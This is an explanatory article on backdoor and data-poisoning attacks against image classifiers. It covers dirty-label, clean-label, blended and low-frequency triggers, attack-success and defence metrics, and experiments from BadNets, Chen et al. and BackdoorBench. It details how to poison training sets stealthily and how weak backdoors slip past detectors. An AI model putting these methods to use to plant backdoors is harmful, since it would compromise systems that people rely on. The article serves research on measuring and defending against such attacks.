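# Blended and low-frequency backdoor attacks on image classifiers

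## Poisoned training images and spatial frequency

A backdoor attack gives an image classifier a hidden behaviour. The classifier works as its owner expects on ordinary images, but when an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it outputs a class that the attacker chose in advance, called the target class. The backdoor is the learned link between the trigger and the target class. Attackers can plant one by tampering with a finished model, but the method researchers have studied most is to put a small number of altered images in the training data, according to Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*. This is possible because developers rely heavily on public datasets and third-party models, which no single organisation can fully vet, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*,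 the final report of a US intelligence research programme.

The best-known triggers are small visible marks, like stickers. A blended trigger is a picture or noise pattern that the attacker mixes faintly into the whole image. A low-frequency trigger consists only of gradual changes in brightness and colour across the image. A person looking through the training set can easily miss either kind.

### One image, from dataset to wrong answer

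CIFAR-10 is a standard research dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. To poison it, an attacker might choose "airplane" as the target class and a three-by-three-pixel black-and-white pattern in one corner as the trigger. The attacker then picks 500 training images at random, stamps the pattern on each and changes each label to "airplane". If one of them is a photograph of a dog, it still clearly shows a dog but is now labelled "airplane". *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) describes these steps as the standard backdoor attack. It is called a dirty-label attack because it uses false labels.

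The victim trains the model on the whole set. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its loss, which measures how badly the predictions fit the labels. Images that the model gets wrong, such as the relabelled dog, change the weights most. The dog's ears and fur don't help to predict "airplane", and neither do the features of the frogs and trucks that the attacker relabelled. But all 500 relabelled images share the pattern in the corner, so the loss falls quickly once the weights link that pattern to "airplane".

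When the attacker later stamps the same pattern on a new photograph of a cat, the model classifies it as an airplane, though it classifies the unstamped photograph as a cat. An ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the attack because the test images don't contain the trigger.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) ran this experiment on MNIST, a dataset of greyscale handwritten digits, with a small convolutional network (a network that slides learned filters across the image). The simplest trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner. They tested all 90 pairs of a true digit and a false label. Error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained without poisoned images, and the network failed to give the false label to at most 0.09% of triggered digits. The attack still worked when triggered images made up 10% of the training data. They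 also trained networks to label every triggered digit as the next digit up, and found first-layer filters in these networks that seemed only to detect the trigger.

The poisoning ratio is the share of training images that carry the trigger, 1% in the dog example. Not all papers count it the same way. Gu and colleagues added triggered copies and kept the originals. Adding 5,000 images to a set of 50,000 gives a ratio of 9.1%, while replacing 5,000 gives 10%. This difference is small compared with the one that arises with clean-label attacks.

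### What the attacker controls

In Gu and colleagues' experiments, a malicious trainer supplies the network. The victim outsources the training or downloads a finished model, and checks only its accuracy. The attacker can poison the data, change the learning rate or even set the weights by hand. Gu and colleagues used some of this freedom when they changed the training settings in some MNIST runs because the training error would not settle otherwise.

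Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a far weaker attacker, something like an insider on a data collection team who can only add a few images to the training set. This attacker doesn't know the model's architecture or any of the other training images, and can't control how the victim trains the model. An attack that works under these conditions is more worrying because almost anyone who contributes images to a dataset could carry it out.

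Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark with working code for 20 attacks and 32 defences, sort their attacks along this line. The data-only group includes:

- BadNets, which they run without any control over training;
- Blended, the whole-image attack of Chen and colleagues, and a later variant, Adap-Blend;
- SIG, which adds a ramp or a wave of brightness;
- LF, an optimised smooth trigger;
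- FTrojan, which writes its trigger into an image's frequency coefficients.

By contrast, WaNet, which bends the image slightly instead of adding anything to it, sits in the group that needs control of training.

In a "data-only" attack, the attacker has to alter only the training data, but the attack can still take a good deal of preparation. LF is the clearest example. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, compute its trigger using a supply of images and the gradients of an already trained classifier. An attacker without access to the victim's model would have to train a surrogate model. Blended requires no such preparation, because any picture can serve as the trigger.

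### Patches and whole-image patterns

The three-by-three corner pattern replaces nine of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, or 0.9%. A local trigger like this is strong and compact but easy to see. Its main advantage is that it can be a physical object. Gu and colleagues also poisoned a detector for US traffic signs (a Faster R-CNN, then a leading design) so that it would label a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign. On test images, 90.3% of the triggered stop signs changed class, while average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without poisoned images. They then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

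A whole-image trigger changes every pixel slightly. Chen and colleagues took a weighted average of each photograph and either a Hello Kitty cartoon or a sheet of random noise, with most of the weight on the photograph, so no single pixel looks wrong. They concede that the attacker must also alter the entire image at test time, which is awkward when the picture comes straight from somebody else's camera. For that situation they used a local pattern instead, a pair of sunglasses. With 57 poisoned images in a training set of roughly 600,000 faces, the model classified more than 90% of triggered test images as the target person.

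Many training pipelines randomly crop and flip images to add variety, and a crop can remove a corner patch entirely. Turner and colleagues got around this by repeating their patch in all four corners. If the pattern covers the whole image, a crop removes only its edges.

Whether a pattern covers the whole image is separate from whether it is low-frequency. Random noise, for example, covers the whole image but varies sharply from one pixel to the next, so it is not low-frequency.

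### Leaving the labels correct

Dirty-label attacks are vulnerable to inspection because their poisoned images are mislabelled. Turner and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a deliberately crude check. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, ran it over a training set with 100 poisoned images among 50,000, and ranked all the images by loss. A person who inspected the 300 with the highest loss would find about 20 of the poisoned images, while 300 chosen at random would contain fewer than one on average. The inspector would miss the other 80, but 20 dogs, frogs and trucks labelled "airplane" should be enough to raise suspicion.

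A clean-label attack leaves every label correct, so the attacker can put the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, such as real airplanes in the example. Adding the trigger without altering the images in any other way works poorly. Turner and colleagues put the corner patch on up to a quarter of the target class's images, and the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one class. Wings and sky already predict "airplane", so the model can classify these images without the patch and learns to give it little weight.

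Before adding the trigger, the attackers altered each airplane image so that a classifier would struggle to recognize it but a person would still see an airplane. One method used a generative model to blend the image partway towards another class. The other added a small perturbation chosen to maximize the loss of a separately trained model. Because these changes make the usual features less reliable, the classifier learns to rely on the trigger.

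Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, changed the images only by adding a signal, and relied on the network picking it up easily and on a larger number of poisoned images. The attack is known in benchmarks as SIG. On MNIST, the signal was a ramp, a brightness increase that grows steadily from the left edge to the right and reaches 30 levels out of 255. It is very hard to see on the nearly uniform black background of a digit. With the ramp on 20% of the target digit's training images, a small convolutional network classified 77% of other digits carrying the ramp as "2" when "2" was the target, but only 23% as "4" when "4" was the target. At 40%, the figures were 85% and 69%. Accuracy on clean digits stayed above 97%.

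Photographs of traffic signs were harder to attack because their texture hid the ramp. Barni and colleagues instead used a sine wave with six cycles across a 32-pixel image, and they often had to make it much stronger at test time than in training. Their success rates for signs average only the seven classes where the attack worked most often, so they overstate its overall success.

They conclude that a clean-label attack needs a much larger fraction of poisoned images, comparing their own 20–40% with 1–4% for an earlier dirty-label attack. This comparison is shaky because their percentage counts only the target class. MNIST has ten classes of about equal size, so 20–40% of one class is 2–4% of the whole training set. If the earlier figure is a share of the whole training set, as is usual, the two attacks used similar numbers of images. The sunglasses experiment is better evidence for their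 conclusion because it needed only about one false label in ten thousand images, although classifying faces is a very different task from classifying digits.

### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness changes from place to place in an image. A clear sky is low-frequency; a chain-link fence seen from a distance is high-frequency. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) puts numbers on this by rewriting an image as a sum of cosine waves, from a constant up to the fastest wave that the pixels can carry. For a row of four pixels with values $g_0$ to $g_3$ it gives four coefficients:

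$$X_k = w_k \sum_{x=0}^{3} g_x \cos\left[\frac{\pi}{4}\left(x+\frac{1}{2}\right)k\right], \quad k = 0, 1, 2, 3$$

Here $w_0 = 1/2$ and the other weights are $1/\sqrt{2}$. With these weights the squares of the coefficients add up to the squares of the pixel values, so the square of a coefficient is the energy at that frequency. Three rows with the same average brightness show the pattern:

| Row | Pixel values | k = 0 (average) | k = 1 (slowest wave) | k = 2 | k = 3 (fastest wave) |
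|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gently rising | 85, 95, 105, 115 | 200 | −22.3 | 0 | −1.6 |
| Alternating | 85, 115, 85, 115 | 200 | −11.5 | 0 | −27.7 |

All three rows have the same average, and the flat row has all its energy there. In the rising row, 99.5% of the energy outside the average is in the slowest wave (k = 1). In the alternating row, 85% of it is in the fastest wave, and the rest is at k = 1 because a cosine does not quite match a strict alternation.

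For a whole image, the transform runs along both rows and columns. A 32×32 image gives 1,024 coefficients per colour channel, by convention arranged in a grid with the slow waves at the top left and the fast ones at the bottom right. Natural photographs have most of their energy at the top left, because colour mostly changes gradually and sharp edges take up little of a picture. Zeng and colleagues cite classic measurements in which the average spectrum falls off roughly as one over the square of the frequency, so doubling the frequency cuts the value to about a quarter. Many triggers leave unusual amounts of energy at the bottom right.

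A low-pass filter, such as a blur, keeps low spatial frequencies and weakens high ones. Averaging each pixel with its right-hand neighbour turns the alternating row into 100, 100, 100, which removes the pattern. The rising row becomes 90, 100, 110, which still climbs by ten at every step. JPEG compression has a similar effect. It divides the image into 8×8-pixel blocks, takes the DCT of each block and rounds the coefficients, generally in coarser steps at high frequencies, where many of them become zero. Strong compression also coarsens the low frequencies, but the high frequencies are affected first.

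An attacker can make a trigger hard to filter out by building it from low-frequency waves. These occupy the same part of the spectrum as the picture's own content, so a filter strong enough to erase the trigger would also damage the picture. There is no sharp cutoff for how low the frequency must be. Barni and colleagues' ramp is close to the lowest frequency an image can hold, while their sine wave completes a cycle about every five pixels, well above the bottom of the range.

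### The standard datasets

Most of the evidence on these attacks comes from four datasets. The accuracy figures come from Wu and colleagues, who trained PreAct-ResNet18, a common 18-layer convolutional network, on unpoisoned data.

| Dataset | Content | Training / test images | Pixels | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, 10 classes | 50,000 / 10,000 | 32×32 | 93.65% |
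| CIFAR-100 | Objects, animals, plants and scenes, 100 classes | 50,000 / 10,000 | 32×32 | 70.97% |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs, 43 classes | 39,209 / 12,630 | 32×32 after resizing | 98.11% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Varied photographs, 200 classes | 100,000 / 10,000 | 64×64 | 57.81% |

The image size given here for CIFAR-100 comes from *The CIFAR-10 dataset* by Krizhevsky, who co-created CIFAR-100. Wu and colleagues list the size as 64×64, which may be an error or may mean they enlarged the images.

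The number of classes also limits clean-label poisoning, because the attacker can poison only images of the target class. One class is 10% of the training set in CIFAR-10, 1% in CIFAR-100 and 0.5% in Tiny ImageNet. In GTSRB the limit depends on the target sign, because some signs have many more photographs than others. A clean-label attack can therefore have a poisoning ratio of 5% on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, unless the ratio refers to the target class alone.

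## How attack success and clean accuracy are measured

An attacker wants a model that misclassifies triggered images and works normally on all others, so researchers test a poisoned model on ordinary test images and on copies with the trigger added. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that it assigns to the target class.

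An attack has worked only if ASR and clean accuracy are both high, because either is easy to achieve alone. A program that labels every CIFAR-10 picture "airplane" has an ASR of 100% if airplane is the target class, but its clean accuracy is 10%, which is too low for anyone to deploy it. An unpoisoned model has high clean accuracy but an ASR near zero. Chen and colleagues aimed for an ASR above 90% with clean accuracy above 95%.

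### Reading clean accuracy

A poisoned model's clean accuracy should be compared with that of a model trained the same way without poisoned images. For Chen and colleagues' face recogniser, that baseline was 97.83%. In one of their attacks, the trigger was a single photograph, and they added five noisy copies of it to the training set under another person's name. Over ten runs, the poisoned models scored between 97.50% and 97.85%. At least one beat the baseline, so a gap of a few tenths of a point probably reflects chance in training rather than the attack. The ASR was 100% in every run, but it was measured only on the photograph itself and 20 new noisy copies, not on other people's faces.

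Clean accuracy is an average over all classes, so it can hide the loss of one. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports results for eight attacks on CIFAR-10, using PreAct-ResNet18 and a poisoning ratio of 10%. At this ratio, the clean-label attack SIG has to put its wave on every training image of the target class, airplane. Clean accuracy under SIG was 84.48%, compared with 93.65% for an unpoisoned model and above 90% for the other seven attacks. The drop of about nine points is close to what the model would lose by misclassifying every image in one of the ten classes. The model never saw an airplane without the wave during training, so it may be unable to recognise ordinary airplanes, which a per-class breakdown would confirm or rule out.

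### What else can happen to a triggered image

Wu and colleagues add a third rate, robust accuracy (R-Acc), which is the share of triggered images that the model still assigns to their true class. Take a photograph of a cat with the trigger on it, where the target class is "airplane". If the model answers "airplane", the image counts towards ASR. If it answers "cat", the image counts towards robust accuracy. If it answers "dog", the image counts towards neither. No image can count twice, so

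$$\text{ASR} + \text{R-Acc} \le 1$$

and whatever is missing from 1 is the share of triggered images that the model gets wrong in some other way.

This missing share matters most after a defence, which may break the link between the trigger and "airplane" but still leave the model unable to recognise the cat. In Wu and colleagues' tests of defended PreAct-ResNet18 models at 5% poisoning, the missing share was smallest on CIFAR-10 and grew through GTSRB and CIFAR-100 to Tiny ImageNet. The number of classes increases in the same order, and they conclude that the right label is harder to recover when there are more wrong ones to choose from. Lower clean accuracy could also explain the larger shares on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, but GTSRB fits their explanation better, because its missing share is larger than CIFAR-10's even though models classify its clean images more accurately.

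### Leaving out the target class

The inequality can fail if triggered airplanes stay in the test set, because a triggered airplane that the model labels "airplane" would count towards both ASR and robust accuracy.

Keeping them in also inflates the ASR. Suppose a dataset has ten classes of equal size and an unpoisoned model ignores the trigger completely. It will still label about 10% of the triggered images "airplane", because about 10% of them are airplanes. It would appear to have a weak backdoor when it has none. Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, therefore count only images from other classes:

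$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\{x \in D_{\text{nt}} : f(T(x)) = y_t\}|}{|D_{\text{nt}}|}$$

Here $D_{\text{nt}}$ is the set of test images outside the target class, $T$ adds the trigger, $f$ is the model and $y_t$ is the target class. Wu and colleagues don't explicitly exclude target-class images in their definition, but their inequality depends on this exclusion.

Even with target-class images excluded, an unpoisoned model's ASR isn't exactly zero. If the model misclassifies 6.35% of images and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it will label about 0.7% of the non-airplanes "airplane". This is the baseline for judging a low ASR on CIFAR-10. The exclusion matters less as the number of classes grows. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, leaving the target-class images in adds at most half a percentage point to the ASR.

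### Scoring a defence

A good defence lowers the ASR and leaves clean accuracy alone. The defence effectiveness rate (DER), which Wu and colleagues took from earlier work, combines the two:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{1 + \max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{CA}})}{2}$$

CA is clean accuracy, and each $\Delta$ is the value before the defence minus the value after it, so $\Delta$ is positive when the value falls. The result lies between 0 and 1, and many papers multiply it by 100.

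Lin and colleagues' results for LF, the optimised smooth trigger, make a good worked example. Their poisoned model had a clean accuracy of 93.19% and an ASR of 99.28%. They then fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it further on a small supply of clean images, equal to 5% of the dataset. Afterwards clean accuracy was 92.37% and ASR was 78.44%:

$$\Delta_{\text{ASR}} = 0.9928 - 0.7844 = 0.2084$$

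$$\Delta_{\text{CA}} = 0.9319 - 0.9237 = 0.0082$$

$$\text{DER} = \frac{1 + 0.2084 - 0.0082}{2} = 0.6001$$

The defence that scored 60.01 still left the backdoor working on nearly four out of five triggered images. The score looks better than that because the 1 in the formula gives 50 points to a defence that does nothing. A defence that lowers accuracy without lowering the ASR scores below 50, so most of the useful range lies between 50 and 100.

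The table compares this case with three others from the same study and with a hypothetical classifier that labels every image "frog". All the real cases use PreAct-ResNet18 with a 10% poisoning rate.

| Attack and dataset | Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LF, CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning | 93.19% → 92.37% | 99.28% → 78.44% | 60.01 |
| Blended, CIFAR-10 | Neural Cleanse | 93.47% → 93.47% | 99.92% → 99.92% | 50.00 |
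| SIG, CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning | 84.48% → 90.80% | 98.27% → 2.37% | 97.95 |
| Blended, Tiny ImageNet | RNP | 56.03% → 34.60% | 99.71% → 0.11% | 89.08 |
| LF, CIFAR-10 | Always answer "frog" | 93.19% → 10% | 99.28% → 0% | 58.0 |

The frog program is useless, yet it scores within about two points of fine-tuning. DER's penalty for lost accuracy is too small to rule out a defence that ruins the model, and the problem is worse on hard datasets, where models have less accuracy to lose. RNP, a defence that removes suspicious neurons, reduced the Tiny ImageNet model's clean accuracy by more than a third and still had a DER of 89.08. Lin and colleagues call RNP's losses on that dataset unacceptable, but a reader could not tell this from the DER alone.

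In the SIG row, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by more than six points, but the formula treats any gain as zero, so the DER is the same as if accuracy had not changed. The original ASR also limits the score. If an attack works on only 60% of triggered images, even a perfect repair can't score more than 80, so DERs are comparable between attacks only when the original ASRs are similar.

DER also can't tell whether the triggered cat is a cat again. Wu and colleagues introduced the robust improvement rate (RIR) for this purpose:

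$$\text{RIR} = \frac{1 + \max(0, -\Delta_{\text{R-Acc}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{CA}})}{2}$$

The minus sign is there because robust accuracy should rise, which makes its $\Delta$ negative. Lin and colleagues don't report robust accuracy, but the inequality bounds it. After fine-tuning, 78.44% of the triggered LF images still went to the target class, so at most 21.56% were classified correctly. The RIR must therefore lie between 49.6, if none of the images that fine-tuning moved out of the target class went to their true class, and 60.4, if all of them did. The DER is 60.01 in both cases.

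### Two controls from 2017

A high ASR doesn't prove that the model has learned the attacker's particular trigger. A face recogniser that had learned to identify anyone in any glasses as the target person, for example, would have a very high ASR on the attacker's chosen sunglasses. But it would also misidentify strangers wearing other glasses, so the backdoor would be easy to discover by accident.

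Chen and colleagues tested whether patterns other than the trigger also activate the backdoor. They applied a "wrong key", such as a different pair of glasses, to faces that did not belong to the target person, and measured the share that the model classified as the target. This rate should be 0%, and it was in every experiment they report.

Chen and colleagues also accepted a prediction only when its probability was above 0.85 and treated anything lower as "not sure", because a system that controls access to a building will often reject a face if it is unsure. They dropped this requirement for the wrong-key test, where it would have made a rate of 0% easier to reach. Most image-classification benchmarks take the highest-scoring class, however low its probability. Under that rule, the attack's success rates would have been the same or higher, so the 2017 figures are conservative compared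 with later ones.

### The BackdoorBench protocol

Attack success rates are hard to compare if they come from different datasets, models and poisoning ratios. For BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues fixed these choices within each setting and tested all 192 pairs of 12 attacks and 16 defences. The settings covered the four standard datasets, five poisoning ratios (0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%) and four models. Three of the models are convolutional networks (PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN and ConvNeXt-tiny). The fourth, ViT-B/16, is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained every model with basic settings, without extra techniques to raise accuracy.

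A complete grid would contain 15,360 pairs, of which Wu and colleagues report 11,492. Some of the missing combinations are impossible, such as a clean-label attack on CIFAR-100 at a 10% poisoning rate.

The clean accuracy of a poisoned or repaired model means little without a baseline from an unpoisoned model of the same architecture on the same dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, unpoisoned VGG19-BN reaches a clean accuracy of 44.94% and unpoisoned ViT-B/16 reaches 76.98%. A clean accuracy of 60% after poisoning or repair would therefore be surprisingly high for VGG19-BN but a sign of serious damage for ViT-B/16.

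### What defence papers leave out

Many researchers don't follow a protocol like this. For *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. They recorded which datasets, models, attacks and metrics each paper used, then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own with 15 defences and five attacks, including Blended.

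| Practice | AI conferences | Security conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Report ASR | about 65% | about 80% |
| Report clean accuracy | about 48% | about 39% |
| Test an attacker who knows the defence | about 55% | about 67% |

The figure for clean accuracy is the most worrying. Part of the gap is understandable, since methods that only flag suspicious images or models have their own measures, such as the false positive rate. But if a defence alters the model, its ASR can't be interpreted without the clean accuracy. For example, in Abad and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100 at 0.5% poisoning, a defence called AIBD reduced the average ASR to 0.0% but left the models with a clean accuracy of 3.5%.

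A score for consistency has the same problem. Abad and colleagues measured how far each defence's ASR varied from its average across MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Of the three defences that looked steadiest, two had reduced clean accuracy to almost nothing on ImageNet-1K, and the third had failed there altogether.

Most of the papers also don't discuss how the defence affects a model that has no backdoor. This omission is odd because a user who doesn't know whether a model is poisoned will often apply the defence to a clean one. Abad and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-100, using each defence's default settings. Average clean accuracy was 82.4% with a defence called BadExpert, but 39.6% with I-BAU and 12.6% with Metasift. They concede that tuning would probably have improved several of the defences, but a user facing an unknown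 attack has little information to guide tuning, so the defaults are a reasonable test.

Another fault is relying on single runs. Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times for each defence, using BadNets on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 at 0.5% poisoning. Clean accuracy barely changed for most defences, but the ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of them. Wu and colleagues also found large swings when they repeated an attack with a different random choice of images to poison. So at low poisoning ratios, a small difference between two single-run ASRs is weak evidence that one attack or defence is better.

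The range of tests is narrow too. Over 73% of the papers used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used ImageNet-1K. BadNets and Blended were the most common attacks, and the five most common all date from 2021 or earlier. Only about 5% of the papers reported how long the defence takes to run, and only nine of the 183 measured how stealthy the attacks were. Many left out the ASR before the defence, which is needed to calculate a DER.

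Abad and colleagues sometimes overstate their case. Their introduction says that researchers almost never test defences against attackers who know about them, but by their own count 58% of the papers do. Their conclusion says that 73% of the papers used *only* MNIST or CIFAR-10, a much stronger claim than the one their introduction makes about the same 73%. Their sample leaves out journals and other conferences, and their experiments cover fewer than a tenth of the defences they reviewed. These problems don't undermine their main complaint, which is based on what the papers failed to report.

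### A low ASR does not rule out a backdoor

All of these measures are based on the assumption that a working backdoor has a high ASR. Riaz and Yu questioned this assumption by studying models with a deliberately weakened backdoor, in which the trigger only occasionally makes the model predict the target class. They compared these low-ASR models with unpoisoned models and ordinary backdoored ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and found that clean accuracy was roughly the same.

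They tried four detectors that look for different signs:

- Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that will send images to each class, and suspects a class whose pattern is unusually small.
- STRIP disturbs an input and suspects it if the prediction hardly changes.
- FreeEagle examines the model's internal representations for a class that attracts the others.
- DeBackdoor searches directly for a trigger with a high success rate.

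All four detectors caught the ordinary backdoors, for both patch and blended triggers, but passed the low-ASR models as clean. On CIFAR-10, FreeEagle flags a model when its anomaly score exceeds 1. The ordinary backdoored model scored 2.511 and the low-ASR one 0.219. DeBackdoor scores triggers using a smoothed version of ASR that runs from 0 to 1. Its best trigger scored 0.91 on the ordinary backdoored model, 0.16 on the low-ASR one and 0.11 on an unpoisoned one.

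If the trigger hardly ever works, it isn't obvious that the model still has a backdoor in any useful sense, and Riaz and Yu don't say in the text how low the ASR had to be. They argue that a bias towards the target class remained, because triggered images still went to that class slightly more often than on an unpoisoned model. They also took triggered images that had failed to activate the backdoor and adjusted the pixels step by step towards the target class. This took about two steps on average, compared with about 30 for ordinary images on an unpoisoned model.

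That comparison is imperfect because it changes both the model and the presence of the trigger. Testing triggered images on an unpoisoned model would have given a better baseline. Still, the gap is large, and together with the remaining bias in the predictions, it is fairly convincing evidence that the link between trigger and target had weakened but not disappeared.

Whether such a backdoor is dangerous depends on the attacker. Riaz and Yu consider a supplier who hands over a finished model and keeps a copy. This attacker can try many images in private and use one that works, while a defender needs a pattern that shows up across many images. Someone who only slips images into a public dataset has no copy to test on, so for that attacker a low ASR is much closer to a failure. The result also means that when a defence lowers the ASR to a few per cent, the ASR alone can't show whether the backdoor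 was removed or only weakened, although Riaz and Yu did not test any repaired models.

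## The blended trigger

The weighted average that Chen and colleagues used in 2017 to make a blended trigger fits in one line:

$$x' = \alpha \cdot k + (1 - \alpha) \cdot x$$

Here $x$ is an ordinary image, $k$ is the pattern that serves as the trigger, and $\alpha$ is the blend ratio, a number between 0 and 1. The formula applies separately to every pixel and colour channel. If a pixel has the value 200 in the photograph and 50 in the pattern, a blend ratio of 0.1 gives

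$$0.1 \times 50 + 0.9 \times 200 = 185$$

The pixel becomes 15 levels darker on a scale from 0 to 255, which few people would notice.

Subtracting $x$ from both sides of the formula gives the size of the change:

$$x' - x = \alpha \, (k - x)$$

The change a blended trigger makes to an image depends on the photograph as well as the pattern. A mid-grey area of the pattern darkens a bright sky, lightens a black coat, and has no effect where the photograph is already the same grey. The blend ratio limits how much any pixel can change, to about 5 levels at a ratio of 0.02 and 51 levels at 0.2.

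If the blend ratio is very small, saving the result as an 8-bit image can erase part of the trigger, because rounding removes any change of less than half a level. At a ratio of 0.02, the trigger disappears wherever the pattern and the photograph differ by less than 25 levels.

### A cartoon and a sheet of noise

Chen and colleagues tried two patterns, a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise, with each pixel value in the noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 255. The attacker generates the noise only once and blends it into every poisoned image, so that the model has a fixed pattern to learn.

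At a blend ratio of 0.2, the Hello Kitty pattern looks like a watermark on a face, while the noise pattern is still hard to notice. This is probably because people recognise a familiar outline even when it is faint, whereas faint noise looks like the grain of a cheap camera. Chen and colleagues support the difference in visibility with example images, so it is a reasonable impression rather than a measurement.

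An attacker can therefore use a higher blend ratio with noise. In the experiments, Hello Kitty was blended into the training images at a ratio of 0.02 or 0.05, and the noise at 0.1 or 0.2.

### Faint in training, strong at test time

The attacker can use different blend ratios in training and at test time. A low ratio is safer in the training images because somebody may look through them. At test time the attacker can use a much higher ratio, because the image often goes to an automatic system that nobody is watching.

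This works because a model that has learned a faint trigger usually responds even more reliably to a strong one. Chen and colleagues report this only as an observation, but the formula probably explains it. Take the pixel from before, with a value of 200 in the photograph and 50 in the pattern. A ratio of 0.02 lowers it to 197, a ratio of 0.2 to 170, and a ratio of 0.5 to 125. All three changes go in the same direction, so the strong trigger contains more of whatever the network learned to detect in the faint one. At a ratio of 1, only the pattern remains. When the researchers fed these bare patterns to their poisoned models, the models always classified them as the target class.

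The attack is much less effective when the trigger is weaker at test time than in training, because it may be too faint for the model to detect. The experiment includes a clear case of this.

### The face-recognition experiment

Chen and colleagues used the YouTube Aligned Face dataset, which consists of video frames labelled with the name of the person shown. They dropped everyone with fewer than 100 frames, which left 1,283 people and about 600,000 images. They divided the images into three non-overlapping sets: one to train the victim's model, one to turn into poisoned images, and one for testing, which has ten images of each person.

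The split was meant to represent an attacker who has never seen the victim's data, but it probably makes the attack a little easier than it would be for such an attacker. The original collection has only 3,425 videos, about two per person, so unless the researchers kept all frames from each video on the same side of the split, many poisoned images would be near-copies of frames in the training set.

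The victim's model was DeepID, a nine-layer convolutional network trained from scratch on faces shrunk to 47×55 pixels. Some people had far more frames than others, so each of the 450 training epochs used 90 images per person, or 115,470 in total. Trained without poisoning, the model had 97.83% accuracy on clean images.

The researchers blended a pattern into 115, 230, 577 or 1,154 faces and labeled them all as one randomly chosen person. These numbers are about 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% of a single training pass, but 0.02% to 0.19% of the 600,000 images. Both sets of percentages only approximate the share of poisoned images used in training, which depends on how the 90-per-person rule treated those images. To measure ASR, the researchers blended the pattern into every face in the clean dataset. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest numbers of poisoned images.

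| Pattern | Training blend ratio | Poisoned images | Clean accuracy | ASR, test ratio 0.1 | ASR, test ratio 0.2 | ASR, test ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 115 | 97.26% | 37.26% | 83.00% | not reported |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 1,154 | 95.59% | 94.01% | 99.92% | not reported |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 115 | 97.73% | 24.20% | 75.44% | not reported |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 1,154 | 97.22% | 94.19% | 99.99% | not reported |
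| Noise | 0.1 | 115 | 97.81% | 3.38% | 38.48% | 68.88% |
| Noise | 0.1 | 1,154 | 96.91% | 44.90% | 95.63% | 100% |
| Noise | 0.2 | 115 | 97.82% | 1.83% | 53.74% | 97.43% |
| Noise | 0.2 | 1,154 | 97.72% | 14.17% | 93.15% | 100% |

The Hello Kitty result in the first row is the most striking. The attacker poisoned only 115 images and changed no pixel in the training set by more than about 5 levels, yet the model identified 83.00% of triggered faces as the target person. The test trigger for this result was ten times stronger than the training trigger. At a test ratio of 0.1, the ASR was only 37.26%.

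The best result for noise with 115 images, an ASR of 97.43%, came at a test ratio of 0.5. Each test image was half noise, which a guard looking at the screen would notice at once. At a test ratio of 0.2, which is hard to notice, the same model's ASR was 53.74%. So the attack with 115 noise images can be hard to see in training, but it can't be both hard to see and nearly certain to work at test time. With 1,154 images, the ASR at a test ratio of 0.2 was much higher, at 93.15%.

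The attack nearly failed when the noise had a ratio of 0.2 in training and 0.1 at test time, with an ASR of 1.83%. Ten times as many poisoned images raised it only to 14.17%. Training at a ratio of 0.1 instead gave a higher ASR at the same test ratio for all four numbers of poisoned images, reaching 44.90% with 1,154 images. An attacker who plans to use a faint trigger should therefore train the model on an equally faint one. But with 115 images and a ratio of 0.1 in both training and testing, the ASR was still only 3.38%, so part of the difficulty is that faint noise is hard for the network to learn.

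The Hello Kitty pattern seems to have been easier to learn than the noise pattern. At a test ratio of 0.2 with 115 poisoned images, both Hello Kitty models had a higher ASR than both noise models, even though the Hello Kitty models were trained with much fainter triggers. One possible reason is that a cartoon has large flat areas, which change many neighbouring pixels in the same direction. Noise changes neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, and these changes partly cancel out when a network averages over small regions. Results from a second network, described below, don't fit this explanation well.

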